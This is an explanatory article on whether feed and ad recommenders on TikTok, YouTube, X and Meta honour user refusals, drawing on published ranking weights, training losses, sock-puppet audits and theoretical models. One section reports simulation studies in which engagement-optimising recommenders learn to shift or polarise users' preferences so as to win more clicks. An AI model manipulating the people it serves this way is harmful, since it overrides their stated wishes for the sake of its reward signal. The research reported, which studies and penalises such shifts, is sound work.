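# Whether Recommender and Ad-Targeting Systems Override What Users Refuse

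## How feeds and ads infer preferences, and what counts as a refusal

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Such systems choose the videos on TikTok's For You feed and YouTube's homepage, and they order the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X. Advertisers on these services pay to reach people, and the platform uses similar predictions to choose who sees each ad, a process called ad delivery. Feeds and ad systems both infer what a person wants mostly from behaviour. Both also let people say no, through controls such as "Not interested" buttons, "See less" settings, filters for sensitive content and opt-outs from tracking. Any explicit act of this kind counts as a refusal.

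*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a person who spends two weeks on articles, explainer videos and news of treatments while a friend waits for test results that may reveal a serious illness. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest in the illness, but the feed may keep showing content about it. If the person then presses "Not interested" on one of these videos, the effect depends on how the service turned two weeks of watching into recommendations.

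### How a feed works

The two weeks left a record. TikTok uses which videos a person watched, finished, liked or skipped, whom the person follows, and what other users with overlapping histories later watched. YouTube reports using over 80 billion signals a day, and relies mainly on watch history for its homepage. Facebook uses counts over fixed periods. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists, for example, how often a user engaged with sports content in the past 30 days. If Meta keeps a similar count for health, it would include videos about the illness for a month after the last one was watched.

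Scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing, so a step that needs less computing first picks out candidates. X released the code behind its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. In the documentation, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is posts from everywhere else, which a model finds by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieving the posts that match best. After two weeks of illness videos, the retrieved posts will include more about the illness. Facebook gathers posts from friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500.

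The system then ranks the candidates. For each one, X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and pressing "not interested". The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and adds up the results. The feed shows the highest-scoring candidates, after some adjustment for variety. TikTok, for instance, replaces a video that is too similar to its neighbours. The person watches or skips what appears, and the system adds that response to the history it uses for the next round.

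A refusal can enter this loop as a filter, which removes a post regardless of its score, or as a signal, which only changes the prediction. X filters out posts that contain muted keywords and posts from blocked or muted accounts. It lists no filter for "not interested", which appears only among the actions that the model predicts. Muting the name of the illness would therefore remove every post that contains it, while pressing "not interested" would only push similar posts down, to the extent that the model learns from it.

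Users cannot tell from a button's label whether it is a filter or a signal. YouTube describes "Don't recommend channel" as a signal "that the channel content likely isn't something you enjoyed watching", although the label sounds like a filter.

### How an ad reaches the same person

For ads, an advertiser first sets an audience, such as women over 40 in one city or people interested in fitness. Advertisers who want to reach the same person then compete in an auction. Instagram gives each ad a "total value score" that combines the bid, the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality, so a lower bid can win. User feedback is part of the quality measure, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

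Platforms have recently taken over much of the work of targeting ads from advertisers. Meta's AI targeting tool, Advantage+ Audiences, doesn't require advertisers to specify any interests or age groups. Instead, it uses people's past purchases and browsing, along with how users it treats as similar have interacted with ads, as Castleman and Korolova explain in *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024).

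When a Facebook user marks "See less" on an ad topic, Meta promises that advertisers can no longer target that user by an interest in the topic, and that the user "won't get as many ads" about it. The promise about targeting is firm, but advertisers no longer have to target by interest. If a clinic lets Advantage+ choose its audience, and the user visited the clinic's website during those two weeks, the setting has no interest category to switch off. Castleman and Korolova offer this as a hypothesis, since outsiders cannot inspect Meta's delivery models, but it closely matches Meta's description of the tool.

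### What people do and what they say

Watching to the end and skipping are implicit signals, behaviour the system treats as evidence of interest or disinterest. Likes and presses of "Not interested" are explicit signals, deliberate statements to the system. Economists make a similar distinction between revealed preference, which is what a person appears to want judging by what they do, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. The two can easily differ, and the same watch time can have different causes. Trattner points out that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true.

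Meta has measured how often these inferences are wrong. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) showed 393 users plain-language descriptions of the interests Meta's software had inferred about them, and collected 7,261 ratings. Users rated about 88.5% of the interests accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without personal interest, and another 29% reflected passing interests. Together, these account for about 8% of all the interests shown, or between one and two per person. That is a fairly good record for inference from behaviour. But users saw only the top-ranked interests, after the software had dropped those with little evidence. That filter would not remove an interest inferred from two weeks of worry about a friend, because there would be plenty of evidence for it.

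Explicit signals could correct such errors, but people seldom send them. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) covers about 7,600 users of a video service, of whom 60% had reported at most one in every thousand videos they saw, and over 95% at most one in a hundred. A likely reason is that the option takes several taps. On TikTok it sits behind a long press or inside the Share menu, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). Meta (2022) had the same shortage when it built "Show less", which supplied far fewer training examples than the billions that come from likes. Many people skip what they dislike, so the absence of a refusal is weak evidence of consent.

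### What people can refuse

Refusals differ in what they cover, and the promises attached to them range from flat exclusion to little more than a hint.

- An item. A Facebook user who hides a post will not see that post again, and Meta adds that hiding helps to reduce similar content. The promise about the item itself is easy to keep: according to *CoNRec* (2026), current systems typically filter out disliked items for good.
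- A source. Unfollowing or muting an account stops its posts, and snoozing does so for a time. Meta's *User Control* also lists a 30-day snooze for all suggested posts.
- A topic. Promises are softest here. Facebook's "Show less" lowers the ranking of similar posts "temporarily". TikTok's topic sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely", according to TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), although the company offers keyword filters for content that people do not want recommended at all.
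- Sensitive content. Meta lets people set how much graphic content or nudity they accept in recommendations. For ads about alcohol, dating, gambling, pregnancy and parenting, or weight loss, Google's *Customize your ads experience* offers a "best attempt" not to show them.
- The use of data. People can turn off personalised ads on Google, or their watch history on YouTube. These settings restrict tracking or profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer interests. They do not exclude any subject. A person who turns off personalised ads and then sees a gambling ad has no broken promise to complain of.
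- The profiled feed as a whole. Facebook's "Following" tab shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without recommendations. In the European Union, as Trattner notes, very large platforms must offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

One innocent reason platforms are less strict about refused topics is that software has to judge what a video is about, and it will sometimes judge wrongly, whereas it can match a keyword or an account exactly. Google gives the example of an airline ad in which someone drinks champagne, shown to a person who had limited ads about alcohol.

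### How a refusal can fail

In Trattner's example, a person presses "Not interested" on an illness video, and another appears a few days later. There are five possible explanations.

The service may never have recorded the refusal. Some of the controls described in YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* are available only to signed-in users, as are Google's limits on sensitive ads. Swiping past a video in annoyance does not count as a refusal, since a skip is only an implicit signal.

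The service may also have read the refusal too narrowly. TikTok tells users that "Not interested" will limit "this type of content", but Grover and Wang, two product heads at the company, have described it as a way to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound. By their description, someone who presses it on a doctor's video has refused only that doctor's videos. But a single press is hard to interpret. In *CoNRec*, the next item that users rejected matched their main disliked interest only 7% of the time.

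The refusal may also have been clear but too weak to outweigh two weeks of watching. This could happen with Facebook's "Show less", because it adjusts a score that many other signals also affect.

Later behaviour can undo a refusal that worked at first. If someone who has refused content about an illness opens a news story about it, the topic can return. Google warns that someone who asks for fewer jewellery ads and then searches for earrings may get ads for earrings. Kaplan and colleagues call the equivalent on TikTok "relapse": an account that resumes watching a topic gets more of it than one that keeps signalling disinterest.

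Finally, the refusal may not reach the part of the service that produced the new video. Posts from friends, suggested posts and ads all appear in one Facebook feed, but Meta runs them on separate systems, according to its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Refusals have also failed to carry over between apps. In a 2021 version of *What are my ad preferences and how can I adjust them*, Facebook told users that their ad-topic choices did not apply on Instagram.

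Only some of these are overrides. A service overrides a refusal when it shows users what they refused, contrary to what it promised or what they could reasonably expect. The clearest case is when other signals outweigh the refusal. If someone presses "Don't recommend channel" and the channel comes back because their watch history favours it, that is an override, whatever the help page says about signals. If the service offered only to show less of something, and the user does see less of it, the service has kept its promise, though a weak one, and has not overridden the refusal.

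It is harder to judge cases where a system relearns an interest that the user had refused. Trattner argues that reading one related article should not end a pause of a stated length, and that seems right, because reading an article is not a request to end the pause. If a person deliberately asks for the topic again, they have changed their mind, and the system should show it again. It is also not an override when someone refreshes their whole TikTok feed and old interests return through new viewing, because TikTok says that the feed will learn again from new interactions.

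If a platform describes a control broadly, as TikTok did, applying a refusal narrowly is an override. If a refusal doesn't carry over to another part of the service, whether that counts as an override depends on whether the platform disclosed the limit. Facebook's note about Instagram limited its promise, though few users would have guessed the limit without reading the note. A refusal that the service never recorded is usually a design fault, unless the app confirmed it on screen.

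### Exposure against a baseline

One unwanted video cannot break a promise to show "fewer" or to "limit". Testing such a promise takes a baseline, which is how much of the refused content would have appeared if the person had refused nothing. The measure is then

reduction = 1 − (exposure after refusal ÷ baseline exposure)

A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 60 of every 200 videos in a person's feed concerned the illness before the refusal, and 12 do afterwards. Part of this 80% drop arose because the person had also stopped watching these videos. If someone with the same history who stopped watching but pressed nothing now gets 16, the button reduced the number by 25%, from 16 to 12. If a brand-new account gets 4, the person who refused still sees three times as many as a new user.

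Researchers can't observe the same person both refusing and not refusing, so they create comparable accounts or groups. Kaplan and colleagues made copies of simulated accounts with identical viewing histories and had them behave differently. Castleman and Korolova randomly assigned half of their participants to press "See less". Developers' routine tests on stored data seldom help, because few of the usual accuracy measures show whether recommendations respect explicit preferences, as *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) observes.

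If the platform promised to exclude a muted word, a single post containing it is a failure. The baseline is still useful, because a feed without the word proves little if the word rarely appeared anyway. The count also has to continue long enough to detect relearning, which a test that ends the day after the refusal cannot do. This is why Trattner wants audits to check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date.

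## Why a system trained on behaviour can outvote a refusal

A service can record a refusal correctly and still keep showing what the person refused. On many feeds, pressing "Not interested" changes only one of several predictions, and the others may still raise the refused topic's ranking. The outcome depends on how much weight the platform gives to a predicted refusal and how much its model has learned from earlier refusals.

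### How a ranking score weighs a refusal

In March 2023 Twitter, since renamed X, became the first major platform to publish the formula behind its feed, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. It was the same kind of weighted sum that X uses now:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability that this viewer takes it)

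Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Negative feedback combined mutes, blocks and requests to see less of a post or its author into one category.

Suppose a viewer has refused a topic. Post A is about that topic and post B is not. With invented probabilities, the 2023 weights give these scores:

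| | Post A (refused topic) | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 8% × 0.5 = 0.040 | 10% × 0.5 = 0.050 |
| Reply | 4% × 13.5 = 0.540 | 1% × 13.5 = 0.135 |
| Negative feedback | 0.4% × −74 = −0.296 | 0.05% × −74 = −0.037 |
| Score | 0.284 | 0.148 |

Post A ranks higher, although the viewer is eight times as likely to decline it. Nearly all of its lead comes from the chance of a reply. If the viewer's refusals lead the model to raise its estimate of the chance that they decline post A from 0.4% to just under 0.6%, the two posts tie. At 1%, post A's score falls to −0.16. Narayanan concluded from the large negative weight that people could improve their feeds by spending some time on refusals, which holds if the model does raise its estimate.

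On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was using at the time. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports about fifteen of them, including these:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Mute | as above | −58.8 |
| Block | as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

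With the new weights and the same probabilities, post A scores 0.067 and post B 0.078. Post B now comes first because X cut the weight of a reply more than it cut the weight of a refusal.

The weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At a thousandth of the probability, a report's weight of −234 subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. After the release, people calculated that one report would cancel 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

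Other parts of the 2026 formula can put post A back on top. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes a bonus for original posts from people the viewer follows who also follow the viewer. For these posts, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20. If post A comes from such a friend, it scores 0.667. Even after the predicted refusal rises to 1%, it scores 0.408, about five times as much as post B. Someone who presses "not interested" on a topic that a friend often posts about should expect to see more of it if they tend to reply to that friend. Muting a word would still work, because X treats that as a filter.

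The code also adds 0.004 points for each second the model predicts the viewer will spend on a post. In 2023 Narayanan had welcomed the lack of such a term, because rewarding a pause promotes content that people cannot help staring at. If the model predicts 30 seconds on post A and 10 on post B, the scores become 0.187 and 0.118, and the refused topic ranks first again. These scores are only calculated from the published weights, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the term's real contribution depends on how X scales the prediction.

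A post with a negative total stays in the pool. The software compresses its score to just above zero, so it ranks below every post with a better total but can still appear if there are too few of those. X also stores scored posts for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can reuse the old scores. Someone who presses "not interested" and immediately refreshes may therefore conclude that the button does nothing.

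X can change the strength of a refusal at any time, and often has. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November. The weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so one refusal now offsets about 79 equally likely likes, down from 86 in August. The 2023 figures changed too. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 retweets, twice the 13.5 in the later list, probably because Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it. A user who refused a topic in the summer could not tell from the app that any of this had changed.

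### How a refusal enters training

A large weight has little effect if the model underestimates the probability that the weight multiplies. The model learns that probability from past behaviour, and many recommenders learn mainly from positive examples. Training gives such a model a person's history up to some point and adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the next item the person watched or liked. A refused item provides no such example, so training pushes its probability down no further than that of an item the person has never seen.

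Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, changed this in a system at Google. They added a "not-to-recommend" term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified notation:

L = − Σ r · log p(item | history) − Σ w · log(1 − p(item | history))

The first sum covers items that got a positive response, and it shrinks when the model gives those items a higher probability. The second covers items that got a negative response, and it shrinks when the model gives them a lower probability. The weights r and w set how much each response counts.

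The choice of w matters a great deal. Suppose that people with a certain history went on to enjoy 100 videos, of which 30 were about illness and 70 about something else. If each response counts as 1, a model trained on these alone will recommend illness videos 30% of the time. Now add one refusal of an illness video. The probability that minimises the loss is

p = 30 ÷ (100 + w)

If the refusal counts the same as a watch, p falls only to 29.7%. Lowering p to 20% takes a w of 50, and lowering it to 10% takes a w of 200. A real model has millions of items and can distinguish between histories, so it would not follow this formula exactly, but the same trade-off applies. A model that gives each press a high weight will also hide things the person wanted, because a single press is a poor guide to what else they dislike.

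Google's researchers applied the new loss to retrieval, the step that picks candidates. This is a good place for it because a ranker can only reorder what retrieval supplies. If most of the candidates are about illness, some will reach the feed however low the ranker scores them.

The refusal can also be part of the history the model predicts from, but that alone may not help. People who refuse a topic often have feeds full of it, and many will go on to watch some of it. A model trained only on what people watched next could therefore learn to treat a refusal as a sign of interest.

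The same problem makes responsiveness hard to measure, because people who pressed the button may well get more of the topic than people who did not. Instead of comparing these groups, Wang and colleagues used a counterfactual simulation. They gave the recommender histories that differed only in how the user had responded to an item, so any difference in the recommendations it returned was due to the response. By this measure the new loss made the system more responsive, and the researchers also found it effective in live experiments on a large commercial service. The simulation captures only the system's immediate reaction, not the weeks of watching that follow, during which the topic could return.

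X's model learns to predict refusals directly. Antipov, citing comments in the code, reports that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. The reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. X set this limit to weaken coordinated complaints, but if someone opens a post from a link in a chat and declines it, their feed may not change at all.

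### Why watching drowns out refusing

Even people who refuse content do so rarely. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* analyses a month of activity on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, and excludes the 71% of users who flagged nothing. The median remaining user watched 4,623 videos. Most of these users flagged at most one video per thousand. At that rate, the median user would have supplied fewer than five refusals alongside thousands of watch times.

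Watch time is unlikely to make up for this on Kuaishou, because the videos that users flagged, with either "Do not recommend" or "Report", had the same pattern of watch time as the rest. Users skipped many of them almost at once and watched many others to the end. Watch time could even rise when a user rejected a video. When users saw a video twice and flagged it only the second time, they watched it for an average of half a second the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. That is almost the same as the 10.5 seconds they spent on the second viewing of videos they saw twice and never flagged.

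The researchers suggest that people look at an unwanted video more carefully before they report it. The video may also keep playing while they search the menus for the button. Either way, refusing adds to the watch time, so a person may send an explicit signal against the video and an implicit one in its favour.

About 8% of these users saw a video again after they had flagged it. This seems to conflict with the statement in *CoNRec* that current systems typically filter out disliked items permanently. But such cases made up only about one in a thousand of the repeated videos, so Kuaishou seems to have had a filter that missed some flagged videos.

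Preferences stated in advance can fade in the same way. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Netflix asks new members what they like, but their recent viewing gradually outweighs their answers. This is mostly harmless for likes, since people's tastes change and few would want to update a form, but under the same rule the system would slowly discard a refusal.

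Replies are ambiguous too, because people reply to things that make them angry. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale. X was more likely to promote a post into "For You" if it clashed with the user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the system seems to learn more from replies than from more common kinds of engagement.

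These users may not have refused anything, since a clash of values is not a refusal. But the study shows on a real feed that a high chance of a reply can promote content the person would not choose, as the example with post A assumed. X may be correcting for this. In the November code, Mick found labels for posts written to attract replies, and a description by X under which such posts get no credit for predicted replies. The final switch that would put this into effect is not in the public code.

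Little research has examined how well feeds match what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found almost no earlier studies that compared ranking algorithms with a simple baseline, such as a chronological feed. Much of the argument has therefore relied on theoretical models.

### A person with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a model in which more engagement can leave people worse off. They treat a person as two decision-makers. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever that item is immediately appealing. A reflective self weighs the content's worth against other uses of the time, but decides only when the impulsive self is not interested. The platform can observe what the person watches but not which self chose it.

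In a simplified version, someone opens an app for one video, which is worth 5 units to the considered self. Later videos are worth nothing to it, and each video, including the first, takes up time worth 1 unit. After each video, the impulsive self plays another with probability p, and otherwise the person stops. The average number of videos is then 1 ÷ (1 − p), and the considered self gets 5 minus that number on average.

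| p | Videos watched | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −5 |

If the platform changes its feed so that p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, viewing doubles and the considered self loses two thirds of its benefit. In an experiment that measures only viewing, this would look like a success. At 0.9 the considered self would be better off never opening the app, and if it can foresee this, viewing falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their fuller model, where engagement climbs steadily until people suddenly quit.

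Higher engagement can also mean that the person is better off. Suppose the platform found four videos worth 5 units each, and the person chose to watch only those four. Viewing would again be 4, but the considered self would gain 16 instead of 1. Because the number of videos watched is the same in both cases, even a platform run only to benefit its users could go wrong by using that number as its guide.

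A refusal could distinguish what users want on reflection from what they watch on impulse, if the refusal itself comes from reflection. When someone presses "Not interested" on gambling clips that they usually watch to the end, the platform gets information that it couldn't get from their watch time. A system that gives more weight to watch time favours the impulse, though nobody decided that it should.

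This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the considered self's benefit is the one that counts, a philosophical position that has to be defended as part of the argument about autonomy. It also assumes a clean division between the considered and impulsive selves, though in practice a person can press a button in irritation or watch a long documentary after careful thought. The numbers are invented, so the model proves that engagement and considered benefit can move in opposite directions, but field studies of self-control are needed to find out how often they do.

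### Systems that change what people want

The two-self model assumes that a person's preferences are fixed and that the system infers them incorrectly. In other models, preferences change in response to the feed, so a system optimized for long-term engagement may increase engagement by changing them.

Suppose a service can show cooking clips, which a person opens 30% of the time, or clips about a subject they dislike, which they open 10% of the time at first. Each clip shown on the disliked subject raises that rate by 10 percentage points, up to 60%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click will always show cooking, for an average of 3 clicks from ten clips. A system that maximises total clicks over the ten clips will show the disliked subject, for an average of 4.5. The early clips get fewer clicks than cooking would, but they make the person more likely to open later ones.

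In a case like this, the system loses engagement when the person refuses early on, but regains it later. This is worse for the person than having their refusals outweighed, because the system's persistence eventually removes the reason for refusing. By the end the person does open the clips, and anyone who looked only at recent behaviour would conclude that the person likes them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive with simulated users. They used records of past interactions to train a model of how preferences change, then used it to predict, before anyone deployed a new recommender, how it would affect people. They defined a range of preference changes as safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside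 it. In the simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The method depends on someone deciding which changes are safe, and it is unclear what a person's preferences would be without the influence of a feed they have used for years.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a similar result with political content. They trained a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most reward. The recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because it could then predict their clicks more reliably. It had no instruction to polarise them, but they had built the simulation so that exposure would shift users' views. The simulation therefore cannot show whether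 real people's views shift as readily.

Both results also require a system that plans ahead. X's published formula does not do so explicitly, since it adds up predicted responses to the current post and has no term for how the viewer may change. A milder version of the incentive could still arise if the company's staff choose weights by testing which ones increase use over several months.

In a 2026 model by Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, a system that considers only the next choice can also get stuck. Its central assumption, according to Salvador, is that exposure to a style of music, film or television increases a person's enjoyment of it up to a peak, and then reduces it. A short-term recommender drops an unfamiliar style before the person comes to like it, and keeps promoting a favourite after the person begins to tire of it. Because it shows the favourite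 so often, the person has more chances to choose it, and each choice seems to confirm that the recommendation was right. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

In some of Knight's simulations, people were better off when the system made a moderate number of errors, because the errors brought variety. Too many errors made the experience worse, and a service could add variety on purpose instead.

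The loop matters for refusals because it requires neither planning nor an impulsive self. When someone tires of a genre and presses "Not interested", that refusal has to outweigh a record of choices that the feed helped to produce. If pressing the button only slightly reduces how often the genre appears, the person will still choose from it occasionally, and the system will count those choices as new evidence of interest. Knight's model contains no data from Netflix, Spotify or any other service, so it cannot show how many people are in this position. But researchers could test its prediction that systems built for short-term engagement will narrow what people see and bore them faster than human editors would. Knight proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and following listeners over time.

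## Tests with simulated accounts on TikTok and YouTube

Outsiders cannot see the ranking formulas of TikTok or YouTube, so researchers use simulated accounts to press the buttons and count the recommendations that follow. These accounts, also called sock puppets, are run by software according to a script. In the two most careful tests, the "Not interested" button removed most of an unwanted topic while the accounts kept pressing it. On TikTok, the topic sometimes returned when the accounts stopped pressing the button and continued watching.

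### Isolating the effect of one button

The baseline for testing a button is a second account that has the same history and behaves the same way at the same time but does not press the button. Any difference between the two feeds is then due to the button or to chance.

Chance strongly affects which videos an account is shown. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two TikTok accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags on the videos the accounts were shown overlapped by only 10% on average. A test therefore has to count how often a topic appears over hundreds of videos, preferably using several accounts that behave identically.

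It is also hard to give two TikTok accounts the same history, because they get different videos from the start. Kaplan and colleagues solved this by copying accounts. They recorded the messages that the TikTok app sent to the company's servers while one account watched and skipped videos, then altered the messages to look as if they came from a new account and sent them again. This gave the new account the same viewing record, although it had never played a video. As a check, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each. The copies got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

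### Pressing and skipping on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues chose three topics. Cooking is common and mostly harmless, fitness videos can worsen worries about body image, and sports betting is rarer and can be addictive. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A second account skipped everything. These are the shares of the 200 videos that were on the topic:

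| Topic | Account that watched the topic | Account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

The betting account got 89 betting videos, while the account that skipped everything got three. A language model classified the videos by topic, using their descriptions and hashtags. When the researchers compared its labels with their own, they found it had missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true cooking shares are probably somewhat higher.

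Kaplan and colleagues then ran a preliminary test with six copies of an account whose feed was full of cooking videos. Two went on watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two pressed "Not interested" on each cooking video. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history.

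The accounts that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first. Pressing it was all that set them apart from the accounts that just kept watching, so the button accounts for the whole difference between 30.5% and 4.75%, a reduction of 84%. On Kuaishou, people also watched a video for longer when they flagged it, which could have weakened the effect of flagging. In this test, pressing the button easily outweighed watching the video.

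The button also worked after few presses, since each account saw only about ten cooking videos (4.75% of 200) and pressed it on each. Cooking videos in general became rarer, although TikTok has many thousands of cooking creators and the accounts had refused only a handful. Grover and Wang's description of the button as a way to skip videos from one creator or with one sound therefore seems too narrow, and the public promise to limit "this type of content" describes its effect better.

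The main experiment had more mixed results. For each topic, the researchers ran the procedure five times with new accounts, fifteen runs in all. In the second phase of each run, two copies of the account skipped every video and two pressed "Not interested" on each video about the topic, for another 200 videos. Both methods led to fewer videos about the topic over time in every run. Pressing the button reduced them significantly more than skipping did in three of five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting.

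In the other five runs, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but the test could have missed a real difference. The researchers counted the topic videos among the 400 that each pair of accounts saw, and required a difference to be significant at the 99% level. If the skipping pair saw 40 videos on the topic, the pressing pair had to see 20 or fewer. A button that removed a third more than skipping did would have failed the test. The comparison also put the button at a disadvantage, because the pressing accounts watched each video first, while the skipping accounts left within two seconds. Someone who hates a topic would probably press the button without watching, but no account did this.

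In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Kaplan advised people to use the "Not Interested" button because it generally works better than swiping past, but warned that some will still find their feed full of content they don't like. TikTok had not responded to a request for comment before publication.

### When the accounts resumed watching

In the third phase, half of the accounts carried on as before for another 200 videos. The other half went back to watching every video on the topic and pressed nothing. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that resumed watching got significantly more of the topic than its twin. The table gives the number of relapses in five runs:

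| Topic | After skipping | After "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

The threshold was again strict. If the account that kept pressing saw five videos on the topic, its twin had to see at least 17 for the run to count as a relapse. Some runs that did not count as relapses may therefore have included a smaller return of the topic.

Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button, so explicit refusals seem to last better than skips. The evidence is only moderate, since two equally durable methods would produce a gap this wide by chance about 7% of the time. TikTok shows few betting videos to accounts with no interest in them, which may explain the low figures for betting. Once the topic had left the feed, these accounts may have received too few betting videos to restart the loop.

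This phase tested what TikTok does when a user refuses a topic and then acts against that refusal. The accounts that stopped pressing watched every betting or cooking video that appeared, so TikTok had new evidence of interest each time. The phase therefore did not test whether TikTok ignores a refusal that the user has done nothing to contradict. Kaplan and colleagues had no third group that stopped pressing and also skipped videos on the topic. If the topic had returned to such accounts, TikTok would have been discarding refusals without new evidence of interest.

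Press coverage has made this point less clear. According to *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, the algorithm "gradually relapses" unless a user keeps giving the same feedback. The accounts that had pressed "Not interested" did change only one thing when they stopped pressing it, because they had been watching the videos all along. But most people who stop pressing "Not interested" on a topic don't then watch all the videos about it.

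The result matters most to people who are trying to give something up. Someone trying to quit betting might press the button for a week and then watch a few betting clips on a bad evening. In one of the five betting runs, an account that returned to watching such clips got significantly more of them. One lapse is much weaker evidence of interest than watching every clip, so responding to it with many more betting clips could count as an override. The experiment cannot show how many clips a person would have to watch to bring the topic back.

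### Six ways to remove a topic from YouTube

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a test of a wider range of refusals on YouTube, run in August 2022. The researchers ran 140 simulated accounts, one of which failed, on four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who campaign against religion), the American political left and the American political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each. It then either repeated one removal strategy 40 times or, as a control, only refreshed the homepage. Each topic had five accounts per strategy and five controls. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video at the start, after the viewing and after the removal stage.

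The viewing raised the topic's share of the homepage from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The strategies then changed that share as follows, averaged over the four topics:

| Strategy | Change in the topic's share of the homepage | Topics with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleting watched videos from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
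| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliking videos already watched | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watching neutral news instead | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Opening a recommended video to dislike it | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshing the homepage | +32% | 0 of 4 |

Accounts that only refreshed the page (the baseline, in the last row) ended with an average of 34% of their homepage on the topic. Those that pressed "Not interested" ended with 3.5%, about 90% less. For three topics, they ended with less than they had seen before watching anything. The exception was the political left, which fell only from 28% to 10%, still above the 6% at the start.

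Each percentage for a strategy and topic comes from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so 2% is a single video. Liu and colleagues give 2% for both antitheism and the political right in their first breakdown, but 4% and 6% in their second. Even with the higher figures, "Not interested" left fewer videos on the topic than most of the other strategies did.

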